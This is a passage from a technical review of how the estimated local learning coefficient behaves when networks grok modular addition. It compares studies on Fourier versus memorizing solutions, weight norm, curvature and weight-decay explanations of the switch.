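(p − 1)(8p − 15) + 4p − 3.

At p = 53 this is 21,477, far below the 148,877 that the table allows. It no longer depends on K.

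Half of this rank, about 10,739, is only a lower bound on λ. Cullen and colleagues say that λ decreases when their nondegeneracy conditions fail, but the drop in rank doesn't determine by how much. The general upper bound, (d + r)/4, is about 46,073. If solutions with the full training rank lie arbitrarily close to the Fourier solution, λ for the training loss is at most 29,786, the value at those solutions, because any ball around the Fourier solution contains a smaller ball around one of them.

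| Solution at p = 53, K = 1,024 | Weights that may change | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, published range | output | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| Random features, exact | output | 27,136 |
| Independent random features, training loss, smooth point | all | 27,136 to 29,786 |
| Generic late-stage formula | all | 80,896 |
| Any smooth solution, full table | all | at most 74,438 |
| Any smooth solution, training loss | all | at most 29,786 |
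| Exact Fourier solution | output | at most 5,539 |
| Exact Fourier solution, full table | all | 10,739 to 46,073 |

The proposed order is therefore correct when the first layer is frozen in both networks. With all weights free, these bounds make the order plausible but don't prove it, because the range for the Fourier solution includes the memorizing values. In a trained network, even small amounts of other frequencies in the periodic neurons can raise the rank far above 21,477, although the extra directions may be too soft for a sampler to detect.

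### The test of the formula

Cullen and colleagues trained networks with several values of p and K and estimated λ at the end of training. The estimate λ̂ grew linearly with p at fixed width K and in proportion to K at fixed p, as the formula K(3p − 1)/2 predicts. They compared only the growth with the formula because the absolute values of λ̂ depend on the sampler. They also tracked λ̂ during training.

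The growth alone can't identify the solution. The frozen-layer value, pK/2, and half the number of weights, 3pK/2, are also linear in p and proportional to K. Their slopes differ by a factor of three, but the estimates can't distinguish them if their scale is unknown. An estimator that detected the same fraction of all weight directions in every network would also show this growth.

The results count against some alternatives. At a fixed training share, the limit set by the data grows like p³, and the rank of an exact Fourier solution with all frequencies grows like p², so neither matches linear growth in p. The data limit also means that, at p = 53 and a 40 percent training share, a smooth solution can follow the formula only up to 377 neurons. Any growth of λ̂ in proportion to K beyond that width needs a different explanation.

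### Disagreement over width

In the 2023 hackathon networks, by contrast, λ̂ grew more slowly than network size. This is closer to what you would expect if a wider network contained the same circuits as a narrower one, plus redundant weights.

Cullen and colleagues conclude from their result that a wide network is not just a small solution with redundant neurons added. They argue that if it were, λ̂ should stay the same at every width. Their argument holds for neurons that add no new directions, but other redundant neurons can raise λ, as in the earlier x₁² example, until the network can produce every detectable change. For exact periodic neurons, the rank levels off at 21,477, so continued growth in λ̂ would suggest that the extra neurons are not exact repeats or that higher-order effects matter.

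The loss function may explain part of the disagreement. The hackathon analysis assumed cross-entropy, which constrains fewer outputs and needs fewer frequencies than squared error. Extra neurons then have fewer independent ways to change the loss, so λ̂ can level off at a smaller network size.

Leftover random weights are another possible cause. Cullen and colleagues used a weak baseline weight decay of 10⁻⁵, which may leave many neurons partly untrained. Under common initialization schemes, the size of a neuron's input weights depends on the number of inputs but not on K. If those weights remain after training, each additional neuron has an activation of about the same size, and the total curvature along the output weights grows in proportion to K. When most directions are soft, λ̂ is roughly proportional to total curvature, so it would also grow roughly in proportion to K.

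A fully trained solution without leftovers should behave differently. Suppose K neurons contribute equally to the output and all their weights have size s. Their combined output is proportional to Ks³ and must stay fixed, so s shrinks like K^(−1/3). The total curvature is proportional to Ks⁴, so it also shrinks like K^(−1/3). A network eight times as wide would have half the curvature and, in the soft regime, half the λ̂. The proportional growth that Cullen and colleagues measured is hard to reconcile with this scaling, unless the number of stiff directions rises enough to compensate.

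The architectures also differ in what "size" means. In the quadratic network, K is the only dimension that changes, and each new neuron adds 2p input weights. In the hackathon networks, all neurons shared the vectors for the input numbers, so adding neurons doesn't add a separate set of weights for every input number. λ̂ could therefore grow more slowly even with the same loss. Training both architectures with both losses and comparing their λ̂ and activation rank would distinguish these explanations.

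## The coefficient during a training run

In a grokking run on modular addition, λ̂ usually rises while the network memorizes, then falls around the time the network generalizes. The estimator uses only the training pairs, yet its curve resembles the loss on unseen pairs. Studies differ on when the fall begins and how sharp it is.

### The first curves

In their hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (2023), Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated λ̂ during training, using p = 53 and checkpoints saved every 60 batches of 64 pairs. They found that λ̂ correlated closely with test loss and concluded that λ̂ detects the change from memorization to generalization. Two runs with different networks and independent sampling, each with 25 equally spaced checkpoints, gave similar curves.

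Panickssery and Vaintrob allowed only steps perpendicular to the loss gradient at the checkpoint, to keep the sampler from drifting toward lower loss when training was unfinished. According to a reply under the post, they used the same gradient direction throughout sampling. The restriction barely changes λ̂ in a trained network, because it removes one direction out of thousands, and in the quadratic model each direction adds at most ½ to λ̂.

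Panickssery and Vaintrob call these mid-training estimates an ad hoc extension to unstable points, with no exact theoretical value for comparison. The estimates were more sensitive to the sampler's settings than estimates at minima, but they were consistent across runs when the settings stayed fixed.

One reader questioned whether the curve shows where the transition happens. Test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply. The reader found no matching turn in λ̂ over the first five to ten checkpoints, only a steeper rise, which the fall in training loss alone might explain. The discussion under the post contains no reply to this objection.

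By the estimator's formula, λ̂ can't be lower than −nβL(w₀), where L(w₀) is the checkpoint's own loss, because the sampled loss is never negative. A network that guesses among 53 answers has a cross-entropy of log 53 ≈ 3.97, so with nβ = 30 the lowest possible λ̂ is −119. Once the training loss has fallen to 0.001, the lowest possible λ̂ is −0.03. Downhill directions can therefore lower λ̂ a great deal early in training but much less later. An early rise in λ̂ can occur in any network that fits its training pairs, whether or not it later generalizes, so the later fall is more informative.

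A public notebook for the devinterp package later repeated the measurement on a small grokking network. λ̂ again followed test loss closely.

### A smooth fall and a sharp one

Bereska and colleagues compared λ̂ with the number of features in a network's hidden layer. Their network for addition modulo 53 turned each of the two input numbers into 12 values and combined both sets of values in a layer of 48 neurons. They trained it for 25,000 steps from a single random seed and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps.

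To count features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each pattern of activations as a combination of a few entries from a larger dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation over all samples, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is 2.6, because rarely used features count for less.

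λ̂ rose at first and then fell smoothly through the rest of training. F dropped sharply when the network generalized, after λ̂ had already started to fall. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network first stores input-output pairs in many overlapping features and then reorganizes them into a compact form of the rule. The correlation between F and λ̂ over the run was 0.908.

They place the sharp drop at "epoch 60", which probably means the 60th checkpoint, at step 15,000. With 1,124 training pairs and batches of 128, an epoch takes nine steps, so the 60th epoch would end at step 540, between the second and third checkpoints. That would leave almost no room for an earlier decline in λ̂.

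On this reading, λ̂ was already falling before the network could answer the held-out pairs. This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that the Fourier algorithm develops gradually before test accuracy jumps. But one seed isn't enough to tell whether the order of the two drops is typical. Bereska and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

### One hundred seeds

Cullen and colleagues averaged the curves of 100 seeds for networks with p = 53 and K = 1,024. Their baseline run lasted 100,000 epochs, with a checkpoint every 100. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while validation accuracy, measured on the held-out pairs, stayed low for a long time. λ̂ peaked before the network generalized and declined as validation accuracy rose. It kept falling after both accuracies had levelled off, then flattened out.

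The coefficient continues to fall after accuracy has stopped changing. Cullen and colleagues attribute this last part of the fall to weight decay, which they think keeps simplifying the network's internal representation. As a result, an estimate taken just after generalization would be higher than one at the end of the run, although the network gives the same answers at both points.

With 100 seeds, the rise and fall are unlikely to be an accident of one run. However, the average hides how abrupt the fall is in each run. If λ̂ dropped in a single step in every network but at different epochs, the average would still decline gradually. Aligning the curves at the epoch where each network reaches 95 percent validation accuracy before averaging them would show whether the individual drops are sharp.

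Cullen and colleagues repeated the measurement with different widths, learning rates, levels of weight decay and values of p. They report the same relationship between λ̂ and generalization each time, so the hump probably doesn't depend on one choice of settings, although the architecture, task and loss function were the same throughout.

### Learning rate and grokking severity

Networks can grok with a long delay or a short one. To compare them, Cullen and colleagues define a grokking severity measure (GSM). For a run of T epochs with training accuracy a_train(x) and validation accuracy a_val(x) at epoch x,

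GSM = (1/T) Σ |a_train(x) − a_val(x)|

if the final validation accuracy is at least 0.95, and GSM = 0 otherwise.

Suppose a network memorizes its training data immediately and its validation accuracy jumps from 0 to 100 percent at epoch 40,000 of 100,000. Its GSM is 0.4, but would be 0.2 if the same run continued to epoch 200,000. The GSM is zero both for a network that generalizes immediately and for one that never generalizes. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing runs of equal length that all end in generalization.

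GSM fell markedly as the learning rate rose, and the trend was similar at other levels of weight decay. The peak λ̂ was also lower at higher learning rates. Cullen and colleagues suggest that larger steps keep training away from sharper regions with a high LLC, so the network spends less time memorizing. They present this as an interpretation, not a result derived from singular learning theory.

A simpler possible explanation for the shorter delay is that a higher learning rate moves the weights further in each epoch. If a network followed the same path twice as fast, its delay in epochs would halve, and so would its GSM.

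The lower peak is harder to explain this way, since a network on the same path would pass through the same maximum. The checkpoints could still miss that maximum, however. A peak that lasts 1,000 epochs spans ten checkpoints, but at ten times the speed it lasts 100 epochs and spans only one. One could test this by spacing checkpoints in inverse proportion to the learning rate and plotting λ̂ against epochs times learning rate. If the peaks still differed in height, the networks must have taken different paths. For example, a network with a high learning rate might begin to learn periodic features before it has finished memorizing.

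### Two operations in one network

*Developmental stages in multi problem grokking* describes a transformer that learned addition and multiplication modulo 113 at the same time. Each input included a marker for the operation. The training set always had 16,900 problems, and 30 to 70 percent of them were additions. If no problem appears twice, a 70 percent share covers about 93 percent of the addition table and 40 percent of the multiplication table. An even split covers 66 percent of each.

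The test losses showed that the network grokked the two operations separately, and that it generalized much faster on the more common one when the split was uneven. At every ratio tested, λ̂ rose quickly as the network overfitted and then declined once, although the hypothesis was that separate grokking would make it fall in distinct stages. The decline began earlier when the split was more uneven.

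λ̂ therefore moved with the start of generalization but didn't separate the two events. The training loss had frequent spikes and the plots show rolling averages, so two drops close together might have merged. Even so, the shift in timing is better evidence for a link than a match within one run, because the experiment changed the training data and both curves moved in response.

### Before, during or after generalization

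| Study | Task | Runs | When λ̂ falls | Shape of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and Vaintrob | addition mod 53 | individual runs | with test loss, though a reader saw no turn in the first checkpoints | no clear step |
| Bereska and colleagues | addition mod 53 | one seed | from before generalization | smooth |
| Cullen and colleagues | addition mod 53 | average of 100 seeds | from before generalization until after it | gradual on average |
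| *Developmental stages in multi problem grokking* | addition and multiplication mod 113 | several training mixtures | as the operations generalize | one noisy decline |

Part of the disagreement about timing comes from different definitions of generalization. Test loss can start to fall long before test accuracy is high, as it did in Power and colleagues' best-known run. If λ̂ started to fall at the same time as test loss, it would peak well before the network answered most held-out pairs correctly. This reconciles the claim that λ̂ follows test loss with the finding that it peaks before the jump in accuracy.

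The gradual fall is harder to reconcile with a simple two-basin picture. If the network sat in a memorizing basin and then jumped to a generalizing one, λ̂ should stay at a high level, drop, and then stay at a lower one. In Cullen and colleagues' curves, λ̂ levels off only at the lower value.

The true λ can't decline smoothly. It stays the same as long as the weights move among zero-loss solutions where the Jacobian has constant rank. It can be lower at a point where the rank drops, but it doesn't decrease on the way there. The estimate λ̂ can decline smoothly, because a direction adds less to it as the curvature in that direction falls, while the same direction adds ½ to λ until the curvature reaches zero. A smooth decline in λ̂ may therefore show that curvature is falling in some directions before any of them becomes degenerate.

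### Why the peak is not the coefficient of a memorizing solution

The volume law applies to a local minimum, and a network with perfect training accuracy may not have reached one. Accuracy requires only that the correct answer has the highest score, so the training loss can continue to fall after accuracy is perfect. The peak and final values therefore may not be the LLCs of the memorizing and Fourier solutions.

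With squared loss, we can see what the remaining errors do. If eᵢ is the error in output fᵢ, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss is

JᵀJ + Σ eᵢ∇²fᵢ.

The first term is never negative in any direction, and at a smooth solution it gives the half-rank rule. The second term can be negative, and it is zero only when the errors are zero or the outputs are linear in the weights. An estimate made on the plateau can therefore reflect both the geometry of the solution and the effects of incomplete fitting.

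A basic test of whether a network has settled is whether λ̂ stays the same across several successive checkpoints. In the runs by Cullen and colleagues, the network passes this test at the end of training but not at the peak, since λ̂ rises before it and falls after it. The height of the peak also varies with the learning rate, so it depends on the course of training. Swaroop's results suggest that even a stable value at the peak might not describe a pure lookup table.

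To get a better estimate, an experimenter could continue training from a plateau checkpoint without weight decay until λ̂ stopped changing and both the training loss and its gradient were close to zero. The estimate would be better only if the network still failed on held-out pairs. With cross-entropy, the experimenter would also have to keep the outputs from growing.

### Correlation over one run

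Two quantities that both fall during training will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated, so the correlation of 0.908 between λ̂ and the number of features is weaker evidence that they measure related things than it sounds. Suppose that over 100 checkpoints one quantity declines in a straight line, while another stays constant for 60 checkpoints, drops once and stays constant again. Their correlation is 0.85. It is also 0.85 if the drop comes after checkpoint 40, so the correlation doesn't show whether the two quantities changed at the same time.

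Bereska and colleagues report p < 0.001 for their correlation. The usual test for this assumes independent observations, but successive checkpoints of one network depend on each other. Averaging over many seeds doesn't solve the problem, because every network memorizes first and then generalizes. Weight size and curvature also change over that sequence, and either could produce a similar correlation.

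One way to remove a shared trend is to correlate the changes between consecutive checkpoints instead of the values. In the example above, the straight line changes by the same amount every time, so its changes contain no information about the drop. Another way is to control for simpler quantities. *Seeking an “Effective Loss” for Grokking in Modular Addition* did this at p = 23 for a different measure, based on the norms of the neurons. After controls for simple measures of magnitude, the coefficient on that measure was slightly negative, and the checks for time trends did not produce a causal explanation.

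A large change in λ̂ during training need not mean that a network has reorganized. *When does the local learning coefficient track circuit* tested λ̂ on small networks that compress several features into two numbers. At the standard setting, the effective rank of the weights jumped cleanly from about 1.81 to 2 in only about a quarter of 20 seeds. In those runs, λ̂ was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. But at a setting where no such jump occurs, λ̂ drifted about three times as much over training as at the standard setting. These networks don't grok, so the result doesn't transfer directly to grokking tasks.

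For modular addition, the corresponding control is a network that memorizes and never generalizes. *Less is More* (2025) included such runs when measuring a different quantity, the local dimension of the network's internal representations of the training data. In runs that grokked, this dimension began to drop when validation accuracy began to rise. In two runs that did not grok, it rose and then stayed mostly flat. Those two runs trained on only 10 and 15 percent of the addition table, so the amount of data could also have affected the dimension. If λ̂ also fell in networks that failed to generalize because of low weight decay, its fall in ordinary runs would be weak evidence of a new solution.

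Another way to avoid the shared trend is to compare many runs and check whether networks with a larger change in λ̂ generalize sooner or later than others. Lakkapragada tried this with a hypothesis based on Arrhenius's law, which relates the speed of a chemical reaction to an energy barrier. The hypothesis is that the time between the memorizing checkpoint, with free energy F₁, and the grokked checkpoint, with free energy F₂, is proportional to exp(b(F₁ − F₂)) for some constant b. The free energy combines the training loss with λ̂ log n.

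Across the 168 networks that grokked, the logarithm of the time fell as F₁ − F₂ increased, but the fit was weak. Lakkapragada considers the negative slope consistent with the hypothesis, although the formula predicts a positive slope if b is positive, as an inverse temperature should be. The analogy also leaves out the barrier, which is the energy a reaction needs to get started. In Arrhenius's law, the speed depends on this barrier, not on how much lower the energy is at the end. Two networks could have matching λ̂ values both before and after grokking and still take very different times to move from one solution to the other. Lakkapragada lists how to estimate the barrier as an open problem.

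## Weight size, curvature and the cause of the switch

λ̂ could fall during grokking because the network reaches a more degenerate solution. It could also fall because the weights shrink, or because the loss curves less steeply along directions that still affect it. All three may happen in the same run. And even if the Fourier solution does have a lower λ, that difference need not be what makes the network switch.

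### Weight norm

The L2 norm of a network is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. When the devinterp notebook's plot of λ̂ and test loss appeared online, a reader asked whether a simpler quantity such as this norm would track test loss equally well. Two participants plotted the comparison and found that the norm followed test loss about as closely as λ̂ did. The person who made the original plot concluded that λ̂ and the norm measure basically the same thing in this setup.

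A reply in the same discussion pointed out that singular learning theory gives no general reason for the weight norm and λ to agree. The norm enters the free energy only through the prior. A Gaussian prior with variance s² adds |w₀|²/(2s²), which doesn't grow with n. The norm can also change while λ stays the same. For example, doubling the input weights of a neuron with a squared activation and dividing its output weights by four leaves λ unchanged, but if each set of weights started with length 1, the neuron's squared norm rises from 2 to about 4.06.

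λ̂ is less independent of the norm, because smaller weights can mean lower curvature. Take a neuron with squared activation that still has its random initial input weights but has output weights of zero. The curvature along each output weight is proportional to the fourth power of the size of the input weights, so halving the input weights divides it by 16. If the curvature was 1, the direction's contribution to λ̂ falls from 0.43 to 0.14 at nβ = 30 and γ = 5. The network computes the same function as before, and λ hasn't changed.

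The weight norm and the estimated LLC, λ̂, can also move in opposite directions. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to do linear regression from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, λ̂ fell while the weight norm rose. Many weights in the final normalization layer went to zero over the same period, which made the outputs insensitive to many other weights. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in λ̂. As λ̂ fell, the network kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones outside the training distribution.

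This example rules out a general equivalence between λ̂ and the norm. It doesn't show that the two rank solutions differently on modular addition, where the Fourier solution may happen to have both a lower λ and smaller weights.

### Curvature

λ̂ can fall a long way without any direction becoming flat. If the curvature along one direction drops from 1 to 0.1, its contribution goes from 0.43 to 0.19 at nβ = 30 and γ = 5. If that happened along 1,000 directions, λ̂ would fall from 429 to 188, while λ stayed at 500.

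Cullen and colleagues compared λ̂ with the trace of the Hessian, the matrix H of second derivatives of the loss. The trace is the sum of the curvatures along all directions. They estimated it by averaging vᵀHv over 100 random vectors v, which avoids computing the whole matrix. In their baseline runs, the trace closely followed λ̂ as it peaked and declined during grokking. After training and validation accuracy had levelled off, the trace started to rise while λ̂ kept falling towards its plateau.

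If most directions are soft, the quadratic formula predicts the close match between λ̂ and the trace during grokking. In that case λ̂ is roughly nβ/(2γ) times the trace, or about three times the trace at these settings. A short chain makes this factor smaller but keeps λ̂ roughly proportional to the trace. During the switch, λ̂ may therefore have been little more than a rescaled measure of total curvature.

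Cullen and colleagues interpret the later divergence as a simplification of the network's internal representation, with the remaining directions becoming sharper. But λ̂ and the trace can also diverge when λ is constant, because the stiffest directions dominate the trace and each of them adds at most ½ to λ̂. Here is an invented example at the same settings:

| Directions | Trace before | Trace after | λ̂ before | λ̂ after |
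|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 stiff ones, h rising from 100 to 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 soft ones, h falling from 0.1 to 0.03 | 100 | 30 | 188 | 76 |
| All | 1,100 | 3,030 | 193 | 81 |

The trace nearly triples while λ̂ falls by more than half, so λ̂ isn't just a measure of total curvature. But λ is 505 throughout, so the fall in λ̂ doesn't show that the network became more degenerate.

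Hoogland and colleagues found a looser relationship between curvature and λ̂ in their regression transformer. The trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian rose with λ̂ until about step 20,000, then fell while λ̂ kept rising. Later all of them fell, until the curvature rose again from around step 120,000. The curvature showed only one of the four stage boundaries they had identified from λ̂.

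### Free energy at a fixed sample size

The free energy alone doesn't establish that the lower λ of the Fourier solution causes the switch. It compares basins at a given number of examples n, which stays fixed during a grokking run, and its formula doesn't include training time.

The formula very strongly favours the Fourier basin. With 1,124 training pairs, log n is about 7.02, so an LLC gap of 100 contributes about 702 nats, or 0.62 nats of loss per example. Leaving aside the bounded terms, a Bayesian learner would favour the Fourier basin even if its training loss were up to 0.62 nats higher. This is a large difference, given that guessing among 53 answers produces a loss of 3.97 nats. If both losses are close to zero, the odds in favour of the Fourier basin are about 10³⁰⁵ to 1, so a sample from the posterior would almost never be in the memorizing basin. The formula can therefore explain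 why a network ends up with the Fourier solution, but not why it first spends thousands of epochs with the memorizing one.

With 1,124 examples, the bounded terms in the free energy can matter as much as the λ term. Lowering the curvature of a well-determined direction tenfold reduces the free energy by ½ log 10, or about 1.15 nats. Doing so along 1,000 directions reduces it by about 1,150 nats without changing λ, which is more than the LLC gap of 100 contributes. Even a Bayesian learner might therefore prefer a basin mainly for its low curvature.

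Gradient descent follows the slope of the training loss plus any weight decay, which doesn't include the volume of a basin, so it doesn't minimize the free energy. Volume could have an effect through noise, since a network that wandered at random would spend more time in larger regions. Cullen and colleagues cite earlier work that approximates stochastic gradient descent as sampling of this kind. But networks also grok when every step uses all the training pairs, which removes the noise from random batches. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks this way with 384 combinations of settings, and of the 356 runs that finished, 297 grokked. Volume could still affect which solutions a random initialization leads to.

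Delayed generalization doesn't require λ to change. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) solves linear models exactly. Some directions in weight space leave all the training predictions unchanged but alter predictions on new inputs. Only weight decay acts along these directions, so the arbitrary initial weights there shrink slowly and test error falls late. With squared loss, a linear model has the same Jacobian everywhere, so λ and all the curvatures stay constant. The delay still requires degeneracy, which provides the directions along which the weights drift.

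### Circuit efficiency

Weight decay, unlike basin volume, directly changes the slope that gradient descent follows. To explain the switch this way, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, suppose that a network can contain both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large output scores with a small weight norm. Under cross-entropy, larger scores lower the loss, while weight decay penalizes the weights that produce them. Training therefore strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the other. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorizes first and switches later.

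Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on unseen inputs and one wrong. The model learned how strongly to weight each table. It grokked when the correct table needed less weight norm but was slower to learn. When the correct table needed more norm, test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally fast to learn, test loss fell without a delay.

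Varma and colleagues then measured efficiency in one-layer transformers at p = 113. Networks trained on random labels needed a larger norm to reach a given score as the number of training pairs grew, but networks that had learned the Fourier algorithm did not. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorizing is more efficient. To test this, they took networks that had learned the full table and continued training them on a small part of it. Below a certain size, test accuracy dropped sharply to near zero, an effect they call "ungrokking". That size was the same for every level of weight decay.

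An explanation based on the LLC also predicts a critical size, if the λ of a lookup table grows with the number of training pairs and the λ of the Fourier solution does not. Extending the hackathon's two fits to p = 113 puts the crossing at about 900 pairs. Varma and colleagues looked for partial generalization between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, a range they chose to be somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. The two estimates are of the same order, but this is weak evidence for the LLC explanation because the first depends on the sampler's settings. The crossing in λ would also be independent of weight decay, since λ describes only the training loss. Ungrokking is therefore good evidence that the disadvantage of memorizing grows with the data, but it doesn't show whether that disadvantage comes from norm or volume.

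The timing of the switch does depend on weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) varied it at p = 97, with ten runs at each level. These are some of the results:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 | – |

If weight decay acted alone, the squared norm would shrink by a factor of e every 1/(2 × learning rate × weight decay) steps. For weight decays between 0.1 and 1.0, the delay between memorization and generalization was 0.87 to 1.25 times as long as this rate implies for the measured drop in norm. The weights therefore shrank at about the rate expected from weight decay alone. This result doesn't establish whether the shrinking caused generalization or only accompanied it.

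The baseline runs of Cullen and colleagues use a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and weight decay of 10⁻⁵ for 100,000 epochs, or about 900,000 steps. By the same calculation, if the optimizer applies weight decay separately from the gradient, as AdamW does, decay alone would shrink a weight by only 0.09 percent over the entire run. Weight decay could then hardly have caused the switch, or the late decline in λ̂ that they attribute to it. The effect could be much larger if the decay term is part of the gradient and the optimizer is Adam, which rescales small gradients. Norm curves from these runs would show whether the weights shrank at all.

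### Interventions on the norm and learning rate

Correlations between norm and generalization can't show which one drives the other, so several groups controlled the norm directly. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, let networks memorize addition modulo 59, then rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the total norm at a chosen value. Left alone, these networks grokked at a norm of about 54.6. The median number of steps to grok was:

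| Held norm | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks grokked at every norm in the table, so the norm doesn't have to fall or reach a particular value before they generalize. But it does have a large effect on the delay. At the lower learning rate, holding the norm about 50% higher made grokking take 19 times as long. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back.

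In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) attribute the switch to the effective learning rate instead. For optimizers like Adam, this is the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights. They trained a transformer on a fifth of the table for addition modulo 117. When they periodically rescaled the weights to keep the norm roughly constant, the network generalized quickly and consistently. In a version with layer normalization, they could trigger grokking after several hundred thousand steps by raising the learning rate to 0.01, but a rate of 0.001 did not trigger it.

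A larger norm lowers the effective learning rate, but this probably doesn't fully explain the delays that Truong and colleagues measured. Going from a norm of 46.4 to 71.0 cuts the effective learning rate by about a third, while changing the learning rate itself by a factor of eight changed the time to grok by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. The norm must have had some further effect in those networks. Truong and colleagues also found that layer normalization weakens the norm's effect on the time to grok, since it decouples the size of the outputs from the size of most weights.

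Other experiments produced grokking with a rising norm. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, 2025) trace many failures to grok without weight decay to rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct answer's score is about 16 above all the others, the computer rounds the loss to zero and the gradient for the correct answer disappears. When they replaced the exponential in the loss with a function that grows more slowly, networks trained on 40 percent of the table for p = 113 grokked without weight decay, and their norms increased substantially. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) also reports that the L2 norm rose as networks generalized on modular addition when they were trained with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

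*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) also reports grokking with no weight decay and a rising norm, but its networks learned partly from the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already grokked. Without the teacher, they grokked within 15,000 steps only if they used weight decay. The result of Prieto and colleagues is stronger evidence because no teacher supplied information about the rule.

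Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because grokking can occur without weight decay, and suggest that gradient descent itself may also tend toward efficient circuits. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model in which generalization is delayed without weight decay, and in which regularization changes the delay or prevents the model from reaching a given test performance. Weight decay is thus one cause of the switch in many experiments, but the switch can happen without it. These findings do not establish that the LLC explains the switch in those cases.

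### Does the LLC gap predict the delay?

If the LLC gap caused the switch, we might expect networks with a larger gap to switch sooner. In Lakkapragada's 500 runs, the difference in free energy only weakly predicted the time to grok. Lakkapragada repeated the test on 60 small networks that learn to compress several features into fewer dimensions. In those networks, whether the relationship was positive or negative depended on the method used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

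The weak relationship counts against a simple version of the LLC explanation, but not decisively. Sampling noise in λ̂ weakens any measured correlation. If half of the variance in the estimated gap were noise, the share of variance explained would be half its true value. The analysis also left out the 332 runs that did not grok, so it doesn't test whether the gap predicts which networks generalize at all.

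The norm has a similar problem as a predictor. In 14 of Kataria's runs, the norm at memorization was almost unrelated to the time to grok (rank correlation 0.06). Runs whose norm fell faster did grok sooner, but a rate measured up to the point of grokking partly depends on how soon grokking happened. By contrast, Kataria's four settings (weight decay, learning rate, network width and training share) explained 73 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the time to grok. The training share had the steepest effect, and doubling it cut the time to about a quarter. This fits both explanations, since memorizing more data requires a larger norm and probably also a larger λ.

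### Controls that would separate the explanations

The norm-holding experiment of Truong and colleagues could test whether λ̂ falls because the weights shrink. They recorded accuracy, norm and how strongly the input weights concentrated on a few frequencies, but they didn't estimate λ̂, which would have to be done at the same checkpoints. If λ̂ fell as much as usual at a constant norm, a shrinking total norm couldn't be the reason. The experimenter should also record the norm of each layer, because one layer's norm can shrink while another's grows, even when the total is constant.

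Grokking without weight decay would provide a second check, because the weight norm can rise while the network generalizes. The modified loss of Prieto and colleagues isn't ideal for this, because it keeps falling as outputs grow, and larger outputs can lower λ̂ on their own. Squared loss avoids this problem, and Gromov's networks grokked with it under plain gradient descent.

Repeating the estimates at the peak and at the end of training with a much larger nβ could separate lower curvature from true degeneracy. A direction with h = 0.1 contributes 0.19 to λ̂ at nβ = 30 but 0.49 at nβ = 3,000, whereas a flat direction contributes nothing at either. If the fall in λ̂ mostly disappeared at large nβ, lower curvature would explain it. The test would require smaller sampler steps and longer chains, and the peak checkpoint would first have to settle into a minimum.

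To test whether basin volume causes the switch, an experimenter must vary the influence of volume while holding the norm fixed. One way is to train some networks on full batches and add different amounts of random noise to others. If volume drives the switch, the noise should change how quickly networks leave the memorizing basin and how long they stay in the Fourier basin. Faster switching alone wouldn't show that volume is the cause, because noise can also help a network cross a barrier in either direction. To settle the question, the experimenter would start networks in each basin and check whether they eventually divide their time between the two in the proportions that the free energies predict.

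## The same comparison in other small tasks

On modular addition, the Fourier solution probably has a lower learning coefficient than a lookup table, at least when the table is large enough. Few researchers have made the same comparison on other tasks. Cullen and colleagues leave other architectures and grokking tasks to future work. Most existing measurements come from tasks without grokking.

### A memorizing network with the lower estimate

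Lakkapragada, who also ran the 500 modular addition networks, mentions the clearest exception in a footnote, without giving numbers. The task was to fit a sinusoidal function, with a wide ReLU network as the memorizing model and a linear regression on sines and cosines as the generalizing one. The ReLU network had the lower λ̂, which Lakkapragada attributes to its many singularities.

The linear model's output is a weighted sum of d fixed waves, so λ = d/2 whatever the model has learned, as long as there are enough data to tell the waves apart. Learning a simple function therefore cannot make the model more degenerate. With 200 waves, λ is 100 both when the target is a single sine, with the other 199 coefficients at zero, and when the target is noise. In this model, λ does not depend on whether the model generalizes.

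A ReLU network can have many more weights than the linear model and still have a lower λ, because some neurons may output zero on all the data and others may duplicate each other. But its λ can't be lower if the network can adjust each training output independently. With N training points and one output per point, the Jacobian of the training outputs then has rank N, so λ = N/2 under squared loss, and the linear model's λ is at most N/2. The lower estimate for the ReLU network therefore means either that it couldn't adjust every training output independently or that the sampler missed many soft directions.

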